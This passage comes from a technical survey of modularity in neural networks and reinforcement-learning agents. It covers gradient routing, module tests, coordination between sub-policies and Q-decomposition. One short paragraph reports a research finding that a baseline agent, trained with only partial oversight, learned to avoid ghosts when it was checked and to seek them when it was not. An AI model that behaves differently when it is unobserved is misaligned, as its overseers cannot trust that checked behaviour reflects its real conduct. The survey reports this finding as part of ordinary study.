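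The agent had to find food while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. After 75 rounds of training, the average returns across six random seeds were −2,799 for the modular controller, −3,778 for a recurrent network and −4,728 for a plain feedforward network. The three had similar numbers of weights. Staples treats the modular controller's advantage over the recurrent network as evidence for the modular structure, and suggests that this structure reduces interference between conflicting drives.

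The evidence for this is weak. With standard deviations of 964 and 628, a t-test on the first two averages gives a p-value of about 0.07. In a three-seed version of the experiment, the modular controller also came first, but the two returns were −515 and −987, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The feedforward network's training was unstable, which makes it a poor baseline. None of the agents came close to solving the task. Food is worth 10 points and an agent loses at least 25 for each step near the predator, so an average return of −2,799 means dozens of such steps per episode.

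Staples reports that control became highly selective. The weights of the four controllers had an average entropy of 0.046, compared with a maximum of about 1.39, which means one controller had almost all the control at any moment. But the loss function directly penalises high entropy, and entropy would be just as low if the same controller were always in charge, so measuring specialisation requires other tests. Staples also did not measure interference, so the suggested explanation remains a hypothesis.

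### Freezing the modules

The simplest way to protect a sub-policy is to stop training it. Arora tried this in a T-shaped maze, where one policy had learned to reach a blue goal on the left and another a red goal on the right. Arora froze both policies and trained only the router on a new task, visiting the red goal and then the blue one. In this case, the policies cannot become dependent on each other through the router, because neither is updated.

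Arora reports that the router learned to combine the two policies, and shows which one dominated at each position in the maze. But the router in the published design receives only the task description, so the weights it gives the two policies should be the same everywhere in the maze. If the dominant policy changes with position, something else must explain it, such as a router that also received the state.

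Freezing a module protects it from changes while a new module trains on top of it, but it doesn't protect the new module. The new module can depend on the frozen module's exact outputs, so a later change to the frozen module could break it. A frozen module also can't improve. If the door behind the red goal moved, the agent would have to unfreeze the policy or learn a replacement.

### Gradient routing

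Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a more selective form of protection. For each piece of training data, the programmer chooses which parts of the network can learn from it. The network computes its output as usual, but a mask blocks the gradient from reaching the other parts. If $h$ is the output of a layer and $m$ is the mask, the layer passes on

$$m\,h + (1 - m)\,\text{stop}(h)$$

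where $\text{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals $h$, so the mask changes what the network learns and not what it computes.

In the small network described earlier, the bids for A and C both passed through one shared weight, and a correction to C lowered A's bid from 1 to 0.9. Masking the shared weight for experience about C would leave A's bid at 1, but C's bid would fall to 0.9 instead of 0.81, so C would learn only about half as fast. A later correction to A could still move the shared weight and change C's bid. Masking the weight for experience about A as well would freeze it.

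In one reinforcement-learning experiment, the agent moved on a 5-by-5 grid with two squares that ended the episode, a diamond and a ghost. The aim was to train the agent to go to the diamond, but the training program had information about which square the agent reached for only some episodes. The agent could tell when this information was available.

Cloud and colleagues trained a policy with two experts and a router. When an episode ended at a square with a visible label, a mask restricted the update to either the diamond expert or the ghost expert, and the router learned to activate the same expert. Episodes without a label updated the whole network as usual. After training, they switched off the ghost expert.

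With labels for 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as many labels. One alternative learned only from labelled episodes and failed to learn the task. Another learned from every episode and was penalized for reaching a labelled ghost and rewarded for reaching any other final square. It learned to avoid ghosts when it was being checked and to head for nearby ghosts when it was not.

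The experts specialised even though most updates had no mask. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to "absorption". Once masked updates have built a skill in one expert, that expert also handles similar unlabelled episodes, which leaves less error for the other expert to learn from. The method keeps a skill in one expert by using the same dependence between experts that makes a mixture of experts hard to separate.

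Stricter separation worked less well than gradient routing when labels were missing. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model on children's stories so that deleting part of it would remove its knowledge of forest stories. They compared gradient routing with a stricter design, in which one expert saw only stories labelled as forest stories and another saw the rest. When some forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest expert didn't remove the knowledge, because the other expert had learned it from those stories.

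Gradient routing controls which expert a correction updates, but not how the correction is computed. Both experts still contribute to the agent's output, so a labelled episode's correction to the diamond expert can depend on the ghost expert's output. The experts' combined output also passes through a shared final layer. Cloud and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic and note that the method requires the remaining policy to behave coherently when one expert is switched off, which won't be true in general.

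### When training tasks reveal the modules

Separate weights don't guarantee that each module learns a useful part of the task. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, asked when a learner can recover the parts from which a set of tasks was built. A "teacher" network has $M$ modules, each a matrix of weights $\Theta^{(m)}$, and builds the first layer of a small network for each task by adding some of them:

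$$W = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}\,\Theta^{(m)}$$

The numbers $z^{(m)}$ say how much of each module the task uses. A "student" with the same structure sees examples from each task but not these numbers. Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly can handle every other combination, provided that three main conditions hold along with some technical ones:

- Every module appears in at least one training task.
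- The tasks connect the modules, so that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.
- The student has no more modules or hidden units than the teacher.

A student trained on every module can still fail on new combinations if the training tasks don't connect all the modules. For example, with six modules, the training tasks might combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student can then fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. A network's hidden units can be in any order without changing what it computes. Modules 1, 2 and 3 must use the same order because the student has to add them together, and so must 4, 5 and 6, but the two groups can use different orders. If they do, adding modules 1 and 6 combines the weights of unrelated units. Training tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 fix this because all six modules must then use the same order.

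Surprisingly few tasks are needed. In this example, three randomly drawn tasks from each of the five pairs, 15 in total, are almost certain to be enough for any mixture of the six modules. However, the proof assumes unlimited examples of each task and a perfect fit, and it doesn't show that gradient descent will find such a fit.

Excess capacity hurts because it allows the student to memorise. With at least as many modules as training tasks, the student can use a separate module for each task without learning what the tasks share. In experiments, a little extra capacity helped training, but recovery got noticeably worse when the student had more than eight times as many hidden units as the teacher or more than twice as many modules. This happened only when each module was either fully present or absent in a task. Extra capacity did no visible harm when tasks could use modules in any proportion.

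Even perfect recovery does not guarantee independent modules, because the theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear transformation. Suppose the true modules are $P$ and $Q$, and the student stores $P + Q$ and $P - Q$. The student can still build any combination of $P$ and $Q$, but if $P$ changes, both stored modules have to change. An agent can therefore be good at new combinations and still fail to confine a change to one module. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for a stricter form of recovery in language models, in which the training data determine each skill and routing step up to relabelling. This form of recovery would rule out blends such as $P + Q$.

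Schug and colleagues also tested their conditions in two grid worlds. In the first, each task combined up to three of eight sets of preferences for coloured objects, and the learner had to predict action values. In the second, it had to predict the best actions for goals that combined a maze, an object, an interaction and a region. The modular learners did better on new combinations than two non-modular ones, and keeping groups of preferences apart during training made the modular learners' value predictions worse. Training used examples of optimal behaviour, so the learners never had to explore or work out which decision had caused a failure.

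### Whether the architecture has to be modular

Separate paths for separate inputs can help a network find the parts of a function. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trained networks on functions that process two inputs separately, add the results and transform the sum. When the target was a bell-shaped function of both inputs, each of the modular network's two paths learned the expected quadratic function, even though the network had only one output to learn from.

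Ordinary networks can also learn to combine parts if they see enough tasks. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained standard networks on tasks like those of Schug's teacher and gave them a description of each task as an additional input. Given enough training tasks, larger networks did better on new combinations. This result and the earlier finding that excess capacity does harm can both hold if the harm occurs only when training tasks are scarce.

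Performance still dropped when a module was missing from training, when groups of modules never appeared together, or when some modules were rare. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) likewise found that vision models need diverse data, not just more of it, to handle new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues obtained good performance on new combinations from networks that share their weights throughout, so such performance does not prove that a network has separate modules.

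Changing the goal during training may itself produce modules. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon used simulated evolution to design logic circuits and small neural networks. With a fixed goal, the evolved networks were usually not modular. When the goal switched every few generations between tasks made from the same subgoals, the networks developed a module for each subgoal and adapted quickly after each switch. In one case, the circuit always had to compare two pairs of inputs, but the rule for combining the comparisons alternated between "and" and "or".

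This suggests training an agent on a series of tasks that each change one part, as when only the last door moves in the three-room task. The evolved networks needed neither separate corrections nor a designed router, since selection used a single overall score for each network. But Kashtan and Alon's result comes from random mutation and selection, and gradient descent might not have the same effect.

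### The designs side by side

Routing counts as separate in this table if the choice between modules does not learn from the same loss as the modules themselves.

| Design | Separate weights | Separate corrections | Separate routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent independent mechanisms | Mostly; input processing is shared | No | No |
| Information-limited primitives | Yes | No; a softmax divides the reward | No |
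| Mixture of experts with a shared network | Only in part | No | No |
| LEXPOL, trained together | Yes, for the policies | No | No |
| LEXPOL with frozen policies | Yes, for the policies | Policies receive none | Yes; only the router learns |
| Insect-inspired controller | Only for the local controllers | No | No |
| Gradient routing with two experts | Yes, except for the final layer | Separate destinations in labelled episodes | Only in labelled episodes |

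## Testing a trained network for modularity

An agent built from separate modules may not divide its work between them as the designer intended, and an ordinary network may develop separate parts that nobody designed. Researchers therefore examine the trained network. In some tests they analyze only the weights, and in others they disable part of the network and record which abilities disappear. Neither kind of test shows directly whether further learning can change one decision without changing the others.

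### Cutting the weight graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each unit is a node, and the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, is the strength of a link. The network is clusterable if its units fall into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. For groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the measure is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

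Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$. The volume $\text{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the link strengths at each of the group's units, so it counts internal links twice. If two groups each have internal links with a total strength of 9, and the links between them have a total strength of 2, each volume is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20 and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2.

Finding the best division is too slow for a large network, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method with 12 groups. With 12 equal groups chosen at random, about 11/12 of each group's links would go to other groups, for an n-cut of about 11. Untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Training on small images lowered the score under nearly all the training methods they tried.

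A lower n-cut might only mean that training had produced a few very large weights. To check this, they shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, often had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled versions. Several large image classifiers trained by other researchers had a lower n-cut than 99 of their 100 shuffled versions.

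They also built a task that a network could solve in separate parts. Each input showed two digits side by side, and the answer was the last digit of their sum. Networks trained on this task were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks that saw two digits of the same class, but their n-cut was no lower. Clusterability therefore reflects separable computation only loosely.

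The n-cut is also a poor measure of whether decision mechanisms are independent. An agent with a separate network for each action would still have links between its groups, because all the networks read the same inputs. The n-cut can also change when no bid does. The rescaling described earlier, which triples a hidden unit's incoming weights and cuts its outgoing weights to a third, can make a unit that links two groups equally seem to belong firmly to one of them. Filan and colleagues normalised the weights when they trained networks to be clusterable, so that the clusters would be meaningful.

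### Modules in a policy network

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. They gave every unit in a policy network a position on a flat surface and penalised long connections:

$$L = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\big((d_{ij} - 0.95)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

The distance $d_{ij}$ between units in neighbouring layers ranges from 1 to about 1.41. A weight of 1 therefore adds almost eight times as much to the penalty on the longest link as on the shortest. During training, the program also swapped the positions of strongly connected units when this reduced the penalty.

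They trained PPO agents in three small grid worlds, using policy networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. In two of the worlds, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and in the third it had to go to the correct one of two keys. After four million steps with a penalty, they removed very small weights and trained for two million more steps without it.

With a strong penalty, the policy networks in the obstacle worlds split into unconnected parts, one for each axis of movement. In the key world, both parts still used the input that identified the correct key, since the agent needs it to choose either kind of move. When the modules first appeared, the average return was 11.4% and 12.5% lower in the obstacle worlds, but only 0.8% lower in the key world.

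To find modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues started with a standard algorithm for finding communities in graphs, then merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised the sum of two scores, isolation and alignment. Isolation is the share of the weight attached to a module that stays inside it. Alignment measures how well the groups match those found from correlations in the units' activity. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, average isolation rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and alignment from 0.24 to 0.83. The values are biased upward because the algorithm picks groups that score well, but the increase shows that the penalty separated the network.

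They then disabled one module at a time by setting all its weights to −50. These are the results over 10,000 episodes for one network in the key world:

| | Up or down moves | Left or right moves | Episodes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Vertical module disabled | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Horizontal module disabled | 97% | 3% | 39% |

This is good evidence about which module produces which moves. In a network trained with a weaker penalty, the separation was less complete, and disabling the horizontal module reduced left and right moves only from 50% to 28%.

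The test provides less evidence about whether the remaining module still works normally, because the two shares must add up to 100%, so one rises whenever the other falls. Soligo and colleagues argue that the remaining modules kept their ability to make decisions, because the proportion of moves that ended in failure did not rise in the obstacle worlds. But a low failure rate per move is weak evidence of good decisions when the agent mostly wanders. In their three-dimensional example, disabling the module for forward and backward moves cut failures among up and down moves from 8.6% to 2.1%, but successes also fell, from 29.7% to 1.2%, because nearly all the moves now left the episode unfinished.

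These modules are also larger than decision mechanisms, since one module controls both left and right. The agents trained with PPO settings that link corrections, including a long sum of advantages and a joint limit on gradient size, so their modules could have separate weights and still receive related corrections.

### Finding the weights that a sub-task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, start from a function that the network can perform and look for the weights responsible. Their method has four steps:

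1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Train a mask that keeps or removes each weight, using only examples of one sub-task and penalising every weight it keeps.
3. Test the masked network on all the sub-tasks.
4. Invert the mask, so that only the weights it removed remain, and test again.

In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to compute $a + b$ and $c + d$, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs. An ordinary feedforward network gave these average accuracies over ten runs:

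| Weights kept | Accuracy on $a + b$ | Accuracy on $c + d$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for $a + b$ | 100% | 1% |
| All the others | 20% | 94% |

Random guessing would score 1%. The network had therefore learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. A recurrent network separated the two sums even more cleanly, scoring 2% and 100% with the inverted mask. Learning addition twice is good for independence but wasteful, because each copy learns only from its own examples.

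When addition and multiplication instead used the same inputs and outputs, the two masks overlapped considerably in the first and last layers, though less in the middle. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are, and warned that the separation might not be enough to prevent interference. A deep Q-network uses the same inputs for every bid, so it is closer to this case, although each action has its own output.

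Masks can also be misleading, because training a mask can produce a good sub-network even from random weights. Béna and Goodman (2021) checked for this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an early version of their work on specialisation, and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. Anyone who uses masks on an agent would need to make the same comparison.

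Csordás and colleagues argue that modules that share no weights prevent interference, because changing the weights for one function does not affect the others. That is true if an update changes only those weights, but ordinary training does not restrict updates in this way. Suppose C's bid comes mostly from a weight of its own and slightly from a weight it shares with A. A mask can remove the shared weight without changing which action wins, which suggests that C does not need it. But a gradient step on C will still change the shared weight, and therefore A's bid.

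### Splitting a policy into smaller policies

In *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, Alikhasi and Lelis (2024) extract sub-policies from a network that was not trained to contain them. In their networks, a hidden unit is inactive whenever its input is negative. Fixing some units as active or inactive and leaving the rest free gives a simpler policy. Each unit can be fixed as active, fixed as inactive, or left free, so a network with one hidden layer of $d$ units has $3^d$ combinations, or 59,049 for ten units.

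They turned these sub-policies into skills that run for a set number of steps, then selected the skills that would make it easiest for an agent choosing at random to reproduce solutions to earlier tasks. In one example, the selected skills reduced an agent's decisions from 39 to 10. An agent choosing evenly among three actions has about one chance in $4 \times 10^{18}$ of producing a particular sequence of 39. With five skills added to those actions, it has about one chance in a billion of making the right ten decisions. In their hardest navigation task, only agents with skills from the decomposed networks learned the best policy.

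This tests whether parts of a policy are useful elsewhere, not whether they are independent. Anyone can split an untrained network of this type the same way, and the resulting sub-policies share many weights.

### Separate modules that do not specialise

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether modules specialise when the right division is known. In their simplest task, each example contained two random numbers and a label for one of several rules, and each rule combined the numbers differently. They trained about 20,000 models on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules, giving the modular models one module per rule. They compared four designs:

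| Design | What determines each module's share of the output |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | There is only one network |
| Modular | Learned scores based on the numbers and the rule |
| Modular, rule only | Learned scores based on the rule alone |
| Perfectly specialised | The programmer assigns one module to each rule |

The perfectly specialised design performed best in most comparisons. Models that learned to divide the work usually did better than a single network, but often only slightly, and a single network sometimes did better when there were few rules. Giving the router only the rule helped but didn't solve the problem.

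Some modules went largely unused while others handled several rules, a failure called collapse. Suppose there are four equally common rules, one module never acts, and another handles both rules 3 and 4. If rule 3 changes, that module must change, and performance on rule 4 may get worse even though a spare module is available. Collapse grew worse as the number of rules increased.

A network can use all its modules equally often without any of them specialising. If a router picks modules at random, for example, there is no collapse, but every module handles every rule. Mittal and colleagues therefore also measured the mutual information between rules and modules, which is 75% of the maximum in the four-rule example and zero with random routing. Their tasks were supervised, with unlimited examples, and they did not tune the training settings for each model, so an agent that has to explore might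 specialise more or less than these models.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) varied how strongly two modules were connected. Each module had 25 recurrent units and received an image of one digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd.

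If the modules have a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them, a standard measure of structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1 - p}{2(1 + p)}$$

$Q$ ranges from 0, when every unit connects to every other, to 0.5, when the modules are disconnected. Even when $Q$ was above 0.4, where each module has fewer than about 70 of the 625 possible connections to the other, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum.

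One of their tests freezes the network and trains a small additional network to identify a digit from one module's activity. In 2021, they scored such results by subtracting the accuracy on the other module's digit from the accuracy on the module's own digit, then dividing by the sum of the two accuracies. Accuracies of 90% and 10% give a score of 0.8, while equal accuracies give 0. In the 2021 version, which had 100 units per module, two of three measures began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49.

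The 2025 experiments also show that specialisation depends on the task and the size of the modules. Modules specialised less when the two digits were strongly correlated, because one digit gave information about the other. When both modules received both images, specialisation depended mainly on each module being too small to recognise both digits by itself. Specialisation also changed over time as information passed between the modules, so measuring a recurrent agent at a single moment could give the wrong answer about how specialised its modules are.

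*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports similar behaviour in recurrent networks. Units responded to a mixture of two independent memory channels unless training reduced the mutual information between two groups of units. With that training, the groups specialised in function before their connections separated.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network to form clusters reduces accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles, and that making modules compete for inputs works better. Filan and colleagues lost little accuracy when they encouraged clusters in small networks, so the loss of accuracy probably depends on the network and the method.

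### A leakage test for agents

Béna and Goodman list "separate modifiability" among the properties a functional module should have, meaning that damage to one module should not affect another. For a learning agent, the relevant change is an update, so a direct test would retrain one decision and measure how much the others change. The test below is a proposal that none of the studies above carries out on an agent. Chang and colleagues came close when they plotted the bids in the early rooms while their agents relearned a later choice.

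The test adds a second set of three rooms to the three-room task, with its own room numbers but the same four doors. Each episode starts in one set or the other at random. Once the agent has solved both, the experimenter makes two copies of it. For the first copy, door D replaces door C in the third room of the first set. The second copy is a control and continues on the original task. The experimenter records all the bids at regular intervals.

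The correct Q-values in the second set never change, during the search or afterwards, because no path leads from there to the changed room. A leakage score can therefore be

$$L = \frac{\text{average movement of the other bids} - \text{average movement in the control}}{\text{movement of C's bid in the changed room}}$$

where movement means the absolute change since the copies were made. In the small network described earlier, training on C alone lowered C's bid from 1 to 0.25 and A's from 1 to 0.5. If A's bid should have stayed at 1 and the control did not move, the leakage is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. With separate networks it would be zero.

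The control is necessary because policy churn changes an agent's preferences even when the task stays the same. Agents should also be compared after C's bid has moved by the same amount, since an agent that has learned nothing new will have little leakage. For policy-gradient agents, the test should use differences between raw scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the policy unchanged.

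The bids for A and B in the second set should have a separate score from those for C and D. A change to C's network can also change C's bids in other rooms, so only changes in the bids for A and B count against independence between mechanisms. If those bids still change when every action has its own network, the cause must be the corrections made to A and B themselves. For example, C's failures may have lowered A's bid in the first set, or the training code may have normalised all the advantages together.

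The first set needs more care because the true values of A and B fall there while the agent is searching for D, so some change in the bids is correct. In a task this small, a program can compute the exact Q-values under the agent's current policy and subtract their change from the change in the bids. This adjustment suits agents that estimate Q-values. Raw policy scores have no such correct value, so the second set gives the clearer result for policy-gradient agents.

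Network size also needs a control. In Chang and colleagues' experiments with six doors, the separate networks together had about five times as many parameters as the single policy network. Widening the single network's hidden layers from 20 to 55 units would make the totals about equal, as would shrinking the separate networks to 6 or 7 units per layer. If the separate networks leak less than the single network at both sizes, parameter count is unlikely to be the reason.

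Chang and colleagues' transfer experiments measured speed, which depends on how soon the agent tries D and how strongly it preferred C, as well as on leakage. An agent with a lot of leakage could therefore transfer faster than one with none if it found D sooner and quickly repaired its other bids. Running the leakage test on the cloned Vickrey society and on PPO with separate networks would help explain why the society learned faster. If the two agents leaked equally, the society's advantage would have to come from something other than keeping its other decisions stable.

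## When the task requires decisions to depend on each other

The leakage test checks for changes in bids that should have stayed the same. But in many tasks, a change in one decision should change others, because the right choice in one place depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Keeping such decisions fully independent can reduce the agent's reward.

### Two sub-policies that must match

Suppose a warehouse robot has to get past a pillar. One sub-policy steers the wheels, another swings the arm, and both choose a side at the same moment. The robot gets past only if they choose the same side. If the wheels go left with probability $p$ and the arm goes left with probability $q$, independently, the chance of success is

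$$P = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If each sub-policy flips its own fair coin, the robot succeeds half the time. If both instead look at one light that is randomly red or green, and both treat red as left, they always match. The probabilities are then:

| | Arm left | Arm right |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels left | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wheels right | 0 | 0.5 |

No values of $p$ and $q$ produce this table. Matching the top row requires $pq = 0.5$ and $p(1-q) = 0$, so $q$ would have to be 1, but then the arm would never go right.

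The robot could also succeed every time without a light if both sub-policies always went left. A fixed convention like this fails only when something can exploit it. If another robot tends to block the side it expects the first robot to take, a shared coin flip still gets the first robot past half the time. With separate coin flips, both sub-policies have to choose the open side by chance, and the best success rate they can guarantee is one in four.

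The sub-policies also have to learn the convention. The slope of $P$ with respect to $p$ is $2q - 1$, so the wheels should go left more often if the arm usually goes left, and less often if it usually goes right. At $q = 0.5$ the slope is zero, and the wheels learn nothing until the arm drifts to one side. How the wheels' policy should change therefore depends on the arm's current policy. The two sub-policies can still have separate weights, since they only need to agree on which colour means left.

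Chen, Qian and colleagues studied the general problem for teams of agents in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026). They call a joint policy decomposable if the probability of each joint action is the product of the agents' individual action probabilities, each of which depends only on that agent's own state. The best joint policy may not be decomposable, but a decomposable one requires far fewer probabilities. For five drones with ten positions and four actions each, an unrestricted joint policy needs about 102 million probabilities per time step, while five local policies need 200 in total.

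Their method optimises agents one at a time, each for the reward it adds to what the earlier agents already earn. If the environment's dynamics are known, the resulting policies earn at least half as much as the best joint policy. Suppose one drone can film field A or field B, and another can reach only field A. If the flexible drone is optimised first and picks A, the other adds nothing, and the team films one field instead of two.

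This guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that an agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one. The pillar task has the opposite property, since one sub-policy gains nothing by going left unless the other goes left too.

Adding up separate values has a similar limit. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) represents a team's value as the sum of one value per agent, and reports much better results on two-player coordination tasks than with fully independent learners or a centralised one. But no such sum can describe the whole pillar task. The values of the two successful combinations would have to total 2 and those of the two failures 0, even though both totals add the same four numbers. Once the arm always goes left, a sum is enough, because only the wheels' choice still matters.

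If every sub-policy observes the full state and there is no opponent to outguess, some optimal policy makes a fixed choice in each state, and separate sub-policies can always represent such choices. The limit on separate policies therefore matters most when the parts of an agent observe different things.

### Which decisions rely on which

The task determines whether one decision has to take account of another, and a graph can show where this happens. Koller and Milch developed such a graph for games with several players in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003).

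A decision rule maps what a player observes to a probability for each action. Decision $D$ relies on decision $D'$ if changing only the rule at $D'$ can change which rules are best at $D$. The relevance graph has an arrow from $D$ to $D'$ whenever $D$ relies on $D'$.

Koller and Milch find the arrows by drawing the game as a causal graph and giving $D'$ an imaginary extra cause that stands for its rule. If the choice at $D$ and the observations it is based on d-separate this extra cause from every payoff that $D$ can affect, then $D$ does not rely on $D'$. Otherwise, $D$ relies on $D'$ in at least one game with that graph, though perhaps not in this one.

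If the agent gets one try in each room of the three-room task, its first decision relies on its last. If it opens C in the third room, A is the only good choice in the first. If it never opens C, no door in the first room leads to a reward, so all four are equally good. The last decision does not rely on the first, because an agent in the third room should open C no matter how it chose earlier. Since each decision relies only on later ones, one can find the best policy by starting in the last room and working backwards. Koller and Milch prove that later decisions never rely on earlier ones if the same player makes both and remembers everything it has seen and done.

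Hidden information can make two decisions depend on each other. In a card game like one of their examples, Ann sees a card that is equally likely to be high or low, then bets or passes. Bob sees the bet but not the card, and calls or folds. Suppose nobody wins or loses anything if Ann passes, and Bob loses 1 if he folds. If he calls, he loses 3 if the card is high and wins 3 if it is low.

| If the other player | Best reply |
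|---|---|
| Ann bets only on high cards | Bob folds, losing 1 instead of 3 |
| Ann bets on every card | Bob calls, breaking even on average |
| Bob always folds | Ann bets on every card |
| Bob always calls | Ann bets only on high cards |

Bob sees Ann's bet, but he needs her rule to infer anything about the card from it. Neither her rule nor his can be settled first, so one has to solve for both together.

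Koller and Milch's algorithm groups decisions that rely on one another into blocks and solves the blocks in order. They tested it on a game in which landowners along a road decide what to build, and each decision relies on those for the plots across the road and directly to the south. With 34 landowners, the full game tree has $3^{68}$ endpoints, but each block contains only two decisions, and the algorithm took about an hour and 21 minutes. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) later described open-source software for analysing such diagrams.

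A single agent can contain the same loop. Suppose a robot's reaching sub-policy receives the label on a box as input, but its gripping sub-policy receives only the robot's stopping position. The reaching sub-policy might learn to stop on the left of fragile boxes, and the gripping sub-policy to grip gently when the robot is on the left. If retraining makes the robot stop on the right of fragile boxes instead, the gripping sub-policy must change too. Giving the gripping sub-policy the label as input would remove this dependence.

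A relevance graph describes the task, whereas the graph behind the modularity criterion describes the learning algorithm. Comparing the two suggests where independence is useful. If two decisions have no arrow between them in the relevance graph, linking their corrections will probably do harm or at best save some data. If one decision relies on the other, its corrections have to reflect what the other does.

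### Modules with separate rewards

Dependence is also unavoidable when each module has its own goal. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave every module its own reward and its own learning process. The selection rule adds up the modules' Q-values and takes the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_i Q_i(s, a)$$

The sum of the modules' value estimates is correct only if they all refer to the same future behaviour. Q-learning violates this condition because it computes each module's values as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that module. Suppose a robot has one module for deliveries and one for charging, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can stop at a depot, which gives each module a reward of 0.6 and ends the task, or go to a junction. At the junction, turning left gives the delivery module a reward of 1, and turning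 right gives the charging module a reward of 1. The robot can turn only one way.

| | Junction, if each module assumes control | Junction, if the robot will turn left | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery module | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Charging module | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

With Q-learning, the robot goes to the junction and earns 0.90 instead of 1.20. The error is always an overestimate, because the modules' separate best outcomes add up to at least as much as the best total they can get together. It also grows with the number of modules. If ten modules each valued the junction as though that module alone chose the action there, their values would add up to 9, although the junction would still be worth only 0.90.

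Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent reaches the best overall policy if each module learns with SARSA, which uses the action the whole agent takes next. But this makes the modules depend on one another. If the charging module's values rose until the robot turned right at the junction, the delivery module would have to lower its value for the junction from 0.90 to 0, even though its goal and reward had stayed the same.

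### Rewards on different scales

Adding Q-values also requires the modules' rewards to be on comparable scales. Suppose a rabbit's food module assigns a Q-value of 0.8 to a step towards food and 0.5 to a step away, while its safety module assigns 0.3 and 0.4 to the same steps. The totals are 1.1 and 0.9, so the rabbit steps towards the food. If another programmer had written the safety module with rewards ten times as large, the module's own preferences would be the same, but the totals would be 3.8 and 4.5, and the rabbit would step away.

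Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with a rabbit, food and a wolf. A single learner has to distinguish 15,625 arrangements of the three, but each module tracks only the rabbit and either the food or the wolf, which leaves 625. When they multiplied the wolf module's reward by ten, the agent that added the modules' SARSA values settled at a lower score.

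Their alternative, Arbi-Q, trains an arbitrator to choose which module picks the next action, without comparing the modules' values. The arbitrator has a separate reward for the agent's overall goal: 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Rescaling the wolf module no longer lowered the score. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating reinforcement learning into a programming language*, had already built this kind of arbitration into a language meant to let programmers reuse modules.

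Someone still has to write the arbitrator's reward, and so decide how much food is worth compared with safety. Simpkins and Isbell cite an earlier proof that, when there are three or more actions, no selection rule can meet five conditions at once: work for any set of modules, respect unanimous preferences, rank two actions without regard to a third, ignore each module's scale, and prevent any one module from always winning. Arbi-Q gives up the last condition by treating the arbitrator as a dictator.

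Choosing one module at a time can also keep the agent from reaching the best compromise. In the junction example, the best compromise is the depot, but modules trained with Q-learning both select the junction, so an arbitrator that can only choose between them never reaches the depot.

### One policy or one for each phase

When a task has several phases, an agent can use one policy throughout or a separate sub-policy for each phase. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) compares the two on tasks where the agent always knows the current phase and the physical state carries over from one phase to the next.

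They first prove that neither design can represent behaviour that the other cannot. Let $\pi_m(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the sub-policy for phase $m$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. One policy that also receives the phase label can copy all of them:

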